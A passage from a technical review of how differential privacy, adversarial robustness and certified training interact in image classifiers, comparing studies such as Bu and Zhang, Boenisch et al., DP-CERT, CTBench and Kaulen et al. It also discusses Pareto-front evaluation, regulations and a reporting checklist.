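5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, and plot the average and the spread.

The results from Bu and Zhang show why the tuning matters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 4/255.

| How they chose the settings | ε_DP = 2 | ε_DP = 4 | ε_DP = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier paper that aimed for clean accuracy | 0.2% | 9.7% | 28.1% | 16.0% |
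| Retuned at each ε_DP for clean accuracy | 1.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Retuned at each ε_DP for robust accuracy at 2/255 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The top row suggests that mild privacy helps robustness and strict privacy hurts it, the middle row suggests that privacy always hurts it, and the bottom row suggests that privacy always helps it. A paper that published only one of these curves could support any of the three conclusions, depending on the curve.

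The table gives one value per setting, with no spread over seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little. Choosing settings by picking the best of many runs on the same private data also reveals a little more about that data, which the ε_DP of a single run does not account for.

### The case that privacy harms robustness

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gave early evidence that privacy and robustness conflict. Its cross-sections of MNIST classifiers' decision boundaries showed that DP-SGD changed the boundaries' shape. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021), the private models had smaller and more fragmented decision regions, so a smaller change to an image could move it into the wrong region. But some models with high noise and a high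 clip norm seemed to resist attack better than non-private ones.

Because the attacks all relied on gradients, Boenisch and colleagues suspected that they had failed. They trained two small MNIST networks with the same range of settings and used three attacks, each on 1,000 correctly classified images. PGD uses gradients and had an L-infinity budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predictions, and moves from a misclassified image along the decision boundary towards the original.

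The table gives the Boundary Attack's success rate within an L2 distance of 1, and the L2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed for 100% success. LeNet is a classic digit classifier, and the custom network follows the earlier paper.

| Training | Boundary Attack, LeNet | Boundary Attack, custom | Carlini-Wagner, LeNet | Carlini-Wagner, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
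| Noise multiplier 1.3, clip norm 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| Noise multiplier 1.3, clip norm 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Noise multiplier 2, clip norm 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Noise multiplier 3, clip norm 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Most of the private models are clearly easier to fool. The exception is the custom network with a clip norm of 1. The Boundary Attack does only slightly better on it than on the ordinary network, and Carlini-Wagner needs a larger change to fool it. A network with the same noise multiplier but a clip norm of 10 has the same ε_DP, yet the Boundary Attack's success rates on the two differ by 65 points. Boenisch and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so a tenfold clip norm meant ten times as much noise in every update. Their results are good evidence that DP-SGD can severely reduce robustness, but much weaker evidence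 that the privacy guarantee itself does so.

In the paper's most striking comparison, the Boundary Attack succeeded 19.1% of the time against the ordinary custom network and 95.3% of the time against a private one with a noise multiplier of 2 and a clip norm of 5. The original tables show that these figures measure adversarial examples, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a review of how goals such as privacy and robustness conflict, cites them as membership inference rates. That reading would mean that DP had exposed the people it is supposed to protect.

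The 19.1% is probably too low as well. Carlini-Wagner fooled the ordinary network on every image with a change of 1.20, while the Boundary Attack fooled it on only 83.2% of images within a distance of 2. The Boundary Attack was evidently far from finding the smallest changes on that network, so the true gap between the two models is likely smaller than 76 points.

### How private training can hide a model's weakness

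DP-SGD can accidentally cause gradient masking, which leaves an attack without useful gradients. Boenisch and colleagues found that the custom networks trained with DP-SGD had more gradients of exactly zero, while their other gradients were very large. In one layer, gradients ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the ordinary network. Zero gradients give an attack no direction to follow, and very large ones can make its calculations unstable.

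On the custom networks trained with a clip norm of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, PGD with a budget of 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. This plateau is not evidence of robustness, because the Boundary Attack fooled the same networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images. PGD's budget also allowed large changes, since changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4.

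Boenisch and colleagues apply several checks from earlier work. If gradients are useful, then:

- attacks that use them should beat attacks that don't;
- repeated steps should beat a single step, and more steps should help;
- a larger perturbation budget should help;
- attacking the model directly should work better than reusing adversarial examples made for a similar model;
- an attack with no distance limit should always succeed eventually.

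They also built three private models that masked their gradients while keeping fairly high clean accuracy. On these models, PGD's success levelled off as the steps and the budget grew, the Boundary Attack did as well as PGD or better, and adversarial examples made for one model often fooled another. Only the unlimited attack showed no sign of masking, with 100% success, so a single check can miss the problem.

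### A theorem for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, try to explain the harm mathematically. Their images have two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains random noise. A network with one layer of ReLU neurons learns to tell two classes apart with DP-SGD. With high probability, its average loss under attack is at most

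clean-loss bound + constant × (TC/m + √(Td) × σ_n/m + √d × σ₀) × ε × d^(1 − 1/p)

Here T is the number of training steps, C is the clip norm, m is the number of neurons per class, and d is the number of values in a patch. The privacy noise has standard deviation σ_n, and the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀. The attacker's budget ε is measured in the Lp norm, so the last factor is √d for L2 and d for L-infinity.

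The middle term in the brackets represents the effect of privacy. Each update adds random noise to the weights. The noise has no consistent direction, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Larger weights magnify whatever the attacker adds to the image. The clean-loss bound also gets worse as the noise grows relative to the strength of the features.

The theorem assumes that the batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset, the learning rate is small, and the features are much stronger than both the noise in the images and the privacy noise. It also assumes that the loss on every test image stays above some fixed positive value. Xu and Chen consider these conditions mild, but a model with two patches and one trained layer is much simpler than a modern image classifier.

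A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss under attack. Privacy noise raises this bound, but the loss itself doesn't necessarily rise. A smaller clip norm C lowers the bound, because σ_n is proportional to C at a given noise multiplier. The theorem is therefore compatible with private models that are robust under the right settings.

Xu and Chen's experiments suggest that private training can reduce robustness, but the evidence is limited. On artificial data, more privacy noise increased the loss under attack for some groups of images. Xu and Chen also weakened the features in real images by adding padding, which shrank the object in each image. With an ε_DP of 3 and an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack on MNIST fell from 95% without padding to 1% with 75% padding, while clean accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. These results include no networks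 trained without privacy, and smaller digits would probably be easier to attack in those networks too.

### The case that private models can be robust

Bu and Zhang argue that earlier papers found a conflict between privacy and robustness because the settings were wrong. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and trained only a new last layer on the private data. The table gives some of their results for a PGD attack at 2/255, with an ε_DP of 2 for the private models.

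| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, robust | Non-private, clean | Non-private, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% | not given | not given |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | not given | not given |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |

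Raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 improves the private model's clean accuracy by 3 points and lowers its robust accuracy by 54 points, without changing ε_DP. Anyone who tuned for clean accuracy would pick one of the least robust models. The non-private models show a milder version of the same pattern.

The best private model beats the best non-private one by only 1.5 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is almost five points lower. The lead grows to 15 points at 4/255, but Bu and Zhang tuned both models at 2/255, so some of that lead could come from settings that don't suit the larger budget.

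The claim that the private models lie on the Pareto front for clean and robust accuracy holds only without adversarial training. When both models train on attacked images, the non-private one reaches 93.4% clean accuracy and 83.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 90.5% and 75.6% for the private one at an ε_DP of 2. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, their robust accuracy is nearly equal, at 71.2% and 70.5%.

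Bu and Zhang also prove that a private classifier can be the most robust classifier in a simple case with two bell-curve classes, one more spread out than the other. The classifier is linear and learns only its threshold. In ordinary training, records from the spread-out class have larger gradients and push the threshold towards the best clean accuracy. Clipping gives every record equal influence, so the threshold can settle at a value that is optimal against attacks of one particular size. The benefit comes entirely from clipping, and the proof omits the privacy noise on the grounds that it averages out.

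### How strong were the attacks?

All of Bu and Zhang's attacks follow the gradients of the model under test. They used the fast gradient sign method, PGD, APGD and BIM, a close relative of PGD. The private model's accuracy under these attacks at 4/255 was between 68.9% and 69.7%. They did not use a gradient-free attack or adversarial examples made for another model, the two kinds of test that exposed masking in the MNIST networks.

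Some signs are reassuring. Robust accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, from 81% at 2/255 to 40% at 8/255 and 1% at 16/255, without the levelling off that Boenisch and colleagues saw. The PGD step size of 0.1 was about six times the 4/255 budget, so every step went to the edge of the allowed region, but APGD used better steps and gave the same result.

Other evidence raises doubts about the CIFAR-10 results. An accuracy of 40% at 8/255 would be remarkable for a network with no adversarial training, since AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of RobustBench's undefended network to zero at that budget. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, PGD badly overestimated the robustness of DINOv2, another network pretrained without labels. On MNIST, Bu and Zhang's ordinary network kept 36% accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 2, although Carlini-Wagner broke similar networks completely at about 1.2.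 Checking the CIFAR-10 results with the full AutoAttack set would take little computation.

### What public pretraining contributed

The private records, and the noise that protects them, affected only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, so the features pretrained on public data account for much of the robustness of both the private and the non-private models. By comparison, Xu and Chen trained a small CIFAR-10 network privately from scratch with an ε_DP of 3. It had 58% clean accuracy and 3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. The networks and the tuning also differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to pretraining.

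Pretraining isn't enough for robustness when private training adjusts the whole network. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Bu and Zhang started from ImageNet-pretrained networks and privately retrained every layer to detect smiles. Against perturbations of 2/255, robust accuracy was between 0.5% and 10.4% for the private models and 1.2% or less for the ordinary ones. Bu and Zhang had not searched carefully for robust settings in this experiment. None of these models is usefully robust, although they describe the private models as nearly as robust as the ordinary ones, or more so.

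A private model can also be more robust than an ordinary one without pretraining. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with small networks trained from scratch, the private model with an ε_DP of 2 kept 69.8% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the ordinary one kept 64.5%. The gap was wider under the stronger APGD attack, with 67.1% for the private model and 53.4% for the ordinary one. On MNIST, the ordinary network was more accurate at the same budget, with 97.9% to the private network's 95.8%.

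Public data also has to resemble the private data. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on upright CIFAR-10 images and then trained it privately on rotated ones. Clean accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A hospital with unusual scans may therefore benefit much less from ImageNet features than these benchmarks suggest.

### DP-CERT: privacy and a certificate together

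Certified accuracy does not depend on how strong an attack the evaluator used. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) combines DP-SGD with randomized smoothing in a method called DP-CERT. Smoothing works best when training includes noisy copies of the images. But if each copy contributed its own clipped gradient, one person's record would have more influence than the privacy calculation allows.

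DP-CERT therefore averages the gradients of a record and its noisy copies before clipping. Suppose C is 1, the original has the gradient (1, 0) and its one copy has (0, 1). Adding them separately would give a combined length of 1.41, which exceeds C. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of 0.71. The record still makes a single contribution with a length of at most C, so ε_DP doesn't change. Smoothing the finished model doesn't change ε_DP either, because it uses only the model and not the training records.

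The table gives results for an ε_DP of 3, smoothing noise of σ = 0.25 and a certified L2 radius of 0.25. Clean accuracy is for the network before smoothing.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Fashion-MNIST, certified | MNIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not private | 94.8% | 9.5% | 55.5% | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% | 53.2% | 88.3% |
| DP-CERT with random noise | 87.6% | 41.8% | 75.8% | 95.7% |
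| DP-CERT with adversarial noise | 87.9% | 44.3% | 75.9% | 96.0% |

DP-CERT is much more robust than plain DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, though its clean accuracy is about two points lower. The table doesn't show how much privacy itself reduces robustness, because the ordinary network wasn't trained on noisy copies. Zhai and colleagues' non-private method certified 71% at the same noise level and radius, which suggests that privacy still reduces robustness substantially, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

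The extra computation is modest because one or two noisy copies per record are enough, and more add little. Wu and colleagues recommend random noise over adversarial noise because adversarial noise takes much longer to generate and gives a similar result. They ran the experiments on eight V100 graphics cards, and for CIFAR-10 they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the test image, the same number as without private training.

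They also measured how sharply the loss changes around individual MNIST test images. Under DP-SGD, the typical image had a much smaller gradient than under ordinary training, but a separate group had very large ones. They suggest that clipping reduces the influence of unusual records, so the model never learns them properly. Private training may therefore make the model more robust on typical images and less robust on unusual ones, a difference that an average over the test set would hide.

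### Where the disagreements come from

Tuning explains much of the conflict between the results of Boenisch et al. and those of Bu and Zhang. In both papers, changing only the clip norm or the learning rate moves measured robustness by more than 50 points at a fixed ε_DP. The most fragile MNIST networks combined a high clip norm with a learning rate not adjusted to match. Bu and Zhang recommend small clip norms.

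Weak attacks explain why a few private models in the 2020 paper looked unusually robust, since a gradient-free attack broke networks with the same settings. Weak attacks may also explain part of Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results, which are hard to compare with those of networks trained from scratch because Bu and Zhang used pretraining.

The two theories are compatible, because Bu and Zhang's describes the effect of clipping and Xu and Chen's is mainly about noise. Boenisch and colleagues separated the two effects by training some networks with clipping but no noise. On the custom network, clipping with a clip norm of 10 raised the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed from 1.20 to 1.38, and adding noise with a multiplier of 1.3 then cut it to 0.45. With a clip norm of 1, clipping raised it to 1.41 and the same noise lowered it only to 1.37. On LeNet, clipping alone lowered it slightly,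 from 1.21 to about 1.11. Clipping can therefore help or hurt robustness a little, depending on the network, while noise mostly hurts it, and badly when the clip norm is too high for the learning rate.

That leaves a smaller disagreement about how much privacy reduces robustness when developers tune both models well and train both for robustness. The best available figures are from Bu and Zhang's adversarially trained models, where an ε_DP of 2 lowers robust accuracy by about 7.5 points at 4/255 and by almost nothing under L2. These figures come from one pretrained network and one kind of attack.

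## Comparing methods when the measures disagree

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) tested the two CIFAR-10 networks below at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and neither is better on every measure. One was trained on images altered by PGD attacks. The other was trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on such images with a loss from proved bounds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
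|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The zero is an estimate. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

### Fixing, weighting or comparing fronts

One way to choose a method is to set a minimum for every measure except one, then rank the methods by the remaining measure. If clean accuracy must be at least 75%, both networks qualify and MTL-IBP ranks first on certified accuracy. Raising the minimum to 80% leaves only the PGD network. This approach works well when the application determines the minimum. In a research paper the minimum is usually arbitrary, and someone who has seen the results can pick one that favours their method.

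Another way is to combine the measures into one score:

score = w × clean accuracy + (1 − w) × certified accuracy

The PGD network wins only if w is above 0.87, but it wins at every w if accuracy under attack replaces certified accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the MTL-IBP paper tuned its method for the plain sum of clean and certified accuracy, equivalent to a w of 0.5, while most papers don't disclose what they tuned for.

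Ranking methods by a weighted score can also exclude a useful compromise. For example, three hypothetical methods might have clean and certified accuracies of (90%, 40%), (70%, 50%) and (60%, 70%). No value of w ranks the second method first, although it is the only one that meets a requirement of at least 65% clean accuracy and 45% certified accuracy.

The remaining option is to train each method with many settings and compare whole Pareto fronts. This doesn't require weighting the measures, but it takes far more computation, and the fronts may cross, which leaves no overall winner. Being on a front is also weak evidence that a network is good, because a network with the highest clean accuracy by only 0.01 points is on the front however badly it does on every other measure.

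### The hypervolume of a front

Researchers often summarize a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region between its points and a chosen reference point. With two measures, each point covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. It is unrelated to the adversarial hypervolume, which describes a single model.

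Suppose a method has three settings, with clean and certified accuracies of (0.85, 0.50), (0.80, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.65). Measured from (0, 0), the area splits into three strips:

0.85 × 0.50 + 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.50) + 0.70 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.425 + 0.08 + 0.035 = 0.54

A rival method with a single published setting, at 0.82 clean and 0.58 certified accuracy, covers an area of only 0.82 × 0.58, or 0.476. But none of the other method's three settings beats it on both measures, and it is the only option for someone who needs at least 0.81 clean and 0.55 certified accuracy. Its area is smaller partly because it has one published setting instead of three.

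*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the hypervolume is popular because it is always larger for a front that is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. The example shows that a larger hypervolume doesn't imply a better front everywhere.

The result also depends on the reference point. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes that a distant reference point favours extreme points. A point that falls short of the reference on any measure adds nothing. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a common rule, which sets the reference for each measure a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on the front. The table applies this rule to all four points together and compares it with two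 other choices.

| Reference point | Three settings | Single point |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.540 | 0.476 |
| (0.685, 0.485), from the rule | 0.0147 | 0.0128 |
| (0.78, 0.50), a user's minimum needs | 0.0020 | 0.0032 |

The last row reverses the ranking. The rule avoids an arbitrary choice, but a new method with an extreme result would move the reference point and change every method's score.

### CTBench and the effect of tuning the baselines

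New methods often look better than old ones because their developers tuned the new method and copied the old results from earlier papers. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues tested this for certified training. They trained networks with six certified methods and two adversarial ones, using the same code, seven-layer architecture and verifier, and tuned each method. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network.

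After tuning, nearly every method improved on its published results, and the old baselines often gained the most. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for interval bound propagation (IBP), the oldest method, and 93.62% for the best newer ones. Tuning raised IBP to 93.80%, while the best newer method, TAPS, reached 93.95%. The relative gap in certified error shrank from 8.15% to 2.48%. Even the remaining gap may be noise, because the averages over three random seeds were 93.82% and 93.90% respectively, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

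MTL-IBP kept some of its advantage over IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, its lead in certified accuracy fell only from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, that lead fell from 0.5 points to 0.1, but MTL-IBP still had almost six points more clean accuracy.

### Kaulen and colleagues' comparison of whole fronts

CTBench still gives one main result per method, tuned mostly for certified accuracy. At 2/255, its version of MTL-IBP gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy over the published one and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy, so neither version beats the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for a whole front for each of four methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. The search works as follows:

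1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the training budget and the method's own trade-off weights.
2. For clean and certified accuracy separately, fit a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train the combination with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, update the models, and continue up to 100 trials.
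4. Repeat the search with three random seeds and merge the fronts, for a total of 300 trials per method and benchmark.
5. Drop near-duplicates, and run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the rest, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The search avoids extreme results by setting minimum values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these were 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy.

The search replaces complete verification with a faster approximation. It tries interval bounds first, then two tighter but slower kinds of bound on the images that remain unproved. On the final fronts, the rank correlation between this approximation and complete verification averaged 0.76, where 1 means the same order. It was at least 0.84 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

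The weak correlation matters because MTL-IBP relies heavily on complete verification at that budget. In CTBench, the faster methods certified only 23% of images for its MTL-IBP network, while the complete verifier certified 64%. The search may therefore have missed good MTL-IBP settings, although its stand-in includes a tighter bound than CTBench's faster methods.

The next table gives the change in clean and certified accuracy, in percentage points, from CTBench's result to a comparable setting on the new front.

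| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +1.7, 0.0 | +2.5, +0.1 | +5.4, +1.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | +8.7, +3.8 | +4.2, +1.8 | +2.4, +0.1 |
| SABR | +2.3, +0.8 | +3.4, −1.1 | +11.5, +6.5 |
| MTL-IBP | +1.1, +0.1 | −0.1, −0.1 | +3.8, +2.9 |

Kaulen and colleagues picked these settings because they compare well with the earlier results. The researchers treat differences below 0.5 points as insignificant. Their code closely reproduced earlier papers' results when run with those papers' settings, so the gains probably come from the search.

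On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP leads at high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP lead at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP lead at high certified accuracy, but the differences are small. On MNIST, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP perform almost identically. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled.

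The 8/255 results also show that the reference point can matter in practice. The paper lists three points from each front, which give these areas:

| Method | Clean and certified accuracy | Area from (0, 0) | Area from the search's minimum values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | (62.2%, 28.3%), (56.9%, 32.8%), (51.0%, 35.4%) | 0.215 | 0.0178 |
| MTL-IBP | (58.8%, 32.6%), (55.0%, 34.7%), (51.9%, 35.7%) | 0.209 | 0.0187 |

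IBP has the larger area when it is measured from the origin, because its clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP has the larger area when it is measured from the minimum values. This ranking might not reverse with the full fronts, which have about a dozen points each, because IBP's three points are further apart than MTL-IBP's, so the missing points would add more to its area.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, though they call this practice "clearly problematic". When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set instead, nearly every front was worse. Published results in this area are therefore probably too high, though some of the drop could come from having fewer training images.

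Random variation also makes a front look better than it is, because the search trains each combination once and lucky runs get onto the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. If the scores of ten equally good settings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the luckiest setting will look about 0.46 points better than it is.

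The searches for the four methods on the two CIFAR-10 budgets and Tiny ImageNet took about 7,500 hours, and complete verification took another 7,200, with one H100 graphics card per experiment. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 made verification six to seven times faster for SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 and barely changed the fronts, while cutting the number of trials degraded them more.

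### Adding cost and privacy

Computing time can be a third measure. CTBench's certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were all timed on the same type of graphics card. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR.

| Method | Clean | Certified | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 3 hours | 36 hours |
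| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 8 hours | 53 hours |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 7 hours | 44 hours |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 31 hours | 31 hours |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 13 hours | 83 hours |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 10 hours | 75 hours |

MTL-IBP beats all the other methods on both accuracies, so it is the only one on the front when those are the only measures. Adding training time brings in SABR and IBP, and then adding certification time brings in TAPS. The front now includes four of the six methods and rules out only two. Fronts generally grow as measures are added. Among 20 methods whose results on different measures are unrelated, about four are on the front with two measures, seven with three and eleven with four.

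The number of runs also grows with each added measure. If ten settings cover a front with two measures, the same spacing takes about 100 settings with three measures and 1,000 with four. Privacy takes especially long to measure. Li and colleagues trained 128 networks for each training method to run their membership inference attack. An MTL-IBP trial at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues about 47 minutes, so training 128 networks would take about 100 hours for one setting. Measuring leakage in all 300 trials would take more than three years on one card.

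Each measure adds its own noise. Certified accuracy varies with the training seed, by a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points in CTBench. In a membership inference test with 10,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means only ten false alarms, with a standard error of about three. Running times depend on the hardware. A model that is truly worse on every measure can still reach the Pareto front if noise makes it look better on just one. If it is worse by one standard error on each measure, the chance of this is 29% with two independent measures and 50% with four.

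No published study appears to have measured accuracy, robustness, privacy and cost together across a front. Several cover part of it:

- *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) compares 37 systems on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, using Pareto fronts. Attacks also made the systems respond more slowly, so a cost measured on ordinary inputs can be too low.
- *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) measures robustness and membership inference for pools of small networks. Choosing the most robust model from a larger pool improved robustness, while privacy risk sometimes rose. The datasets were tiny, and both attacks were basic.
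- *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extends Torp and colleagues' work on reconstructing training faces to more defences. The relationship between leakage and robust accuracy was much clearer when the attacks adapted to each defence. A front drawn with weak privacy attacks could therefore have the wrong shape.

The DP-CERT experiments by Wu and colleagues come close to a full comparison because they report clean and certified accuracy at a stated ε_DP, but they don't weigh computing time against the other measures. Cresswell notes that combining private and adversarial training greatly increases time and memory use, so leaving them out would hide a large part of the trade-off.

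### Frameworks with many metrics

Some researchers have tried to resolve disagreements between measures by reporting more of them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines 23 metrics. Six describe the test data, including how many of the network's neurons the altered images activate and how visible the changes are. The other 17 describe the model, including its accuracy under attack, its confidence when wrong, its errors on snowy or blurred images, and the distance between inputs and its decision boundary. None measures certificates, the amount of computation required or privacy.

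The framework has no rule for combining the metrics, and they often disagree. On ImageNet, the average boundary distance was 35.2 for an undefended network and 18.1 for a PGD-trained one, although the PGD-trained network was more accurate under an L-infinity attack (5.5% versus 0%). This is probably because the metric measures distance in random directions, while an attacker picks the worst direction. Guo, Bao and colleagues recommend the metric for random noise, where it makes more sense.

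The paper also has errors. Its formula for accuracy under attack counts the images the model gets wrong, whereas its tables give the share it gets right, so copying the formula would mislead. The paper concludes that L-infinity changes are harder to see than L2 changes, but its CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. For the PGD-trained network, the average structural similarity to the original was 96.1% for L-infinity and 99.7% for L2.

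A list of 23 metrics is useful for finding out why a model fails, but less useful for choosing between models, because almost every model will be best on at least one of them.

### What official texts ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article names no robustness metric and sets no level. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, tampering with training data and attacks on confidentiality. They must also declare accuracy levels and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness.

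Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to inform that work by connecting the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research. There is still some time, since Article 15 starts to apply to the two groups of high-risk systems on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

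The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards is closer to the measures in use. The first part, a technical report from ISO (2021), has a section on statistical robustness metrics. The second, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, the same three outcomes as a complete verifier with a time limit. The second part's section headings list criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, but don't mention certified accuracy or a certified radius. ISO (2025) circulated the third part, on statistical methods, as a draft for comment.

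*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks and mitigations. It provides a shared vocabulary for threat models but does not set a pass mark. In presentation slides, Vassilev writes that it is impossible to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, and that organisations have to set their own priorities for each system. A developer could therefore follow all these texts and still have to decide which measures to report.

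### A reporting checklist

Each item below would have prevented a mistake or an unclear result described earlier.

1. State the threat model, and give a robustness curve as well as accuracy at one budget. Rankings can change a lot with the budget, as Scionis and colleagues found.
2. Name the attacks, the software library and the number of steps, and include an attack that uses no gradients. The same attack can be far weaker in one library than in another.
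3. Put clean accuracy next to every robustness figure. A small verifiable network had a low attack success rate mainly because it had few correct answers to lose.
4. For randomized smoothing, give N, α, σ and certified accuracy at several radii. With enough noise, a classifier that always answers "cat" can have a higher average certified radius than every trained model.
5. For complete verification, give the time limit and the share of timeouts. Without them, readers can't tell how far the true robust accuracy might be above the certified figure.
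6. For a similarity threshold, check with people how visible the changes are. Two attacks with the same LPIPS threshold can differ greatly in how often people notice them.
7. For privacy, report how many members a strong attack finds at a low false positive rate. Attacks with almost equal accuracy can differ enormously on this.
8. For private training, give the clip norm and learning rate as well as ε_DP. Changing the learning rate alone made Bu and Zhang's private models far less robust.
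9. Tune the baselines as thoroughly as the new method, say what the tuning aimed for, and keep the test set out of it. Tuning removed most of the claimed advance on MNIST in CTBench.
10. Repeat the training with several seeds and give the spread. Some of the settings on Kaulen and colleagues' fronts were there by luck.
11. Publish every point on the front, and give the reference point with any hypervolume. Moving it can change which method wins.
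12. Give the hardware and the hours for training, tuning and certification. MTL-IBP beat five other methods on accuracy in CTBench, but three of them were still worth considering once time counted.
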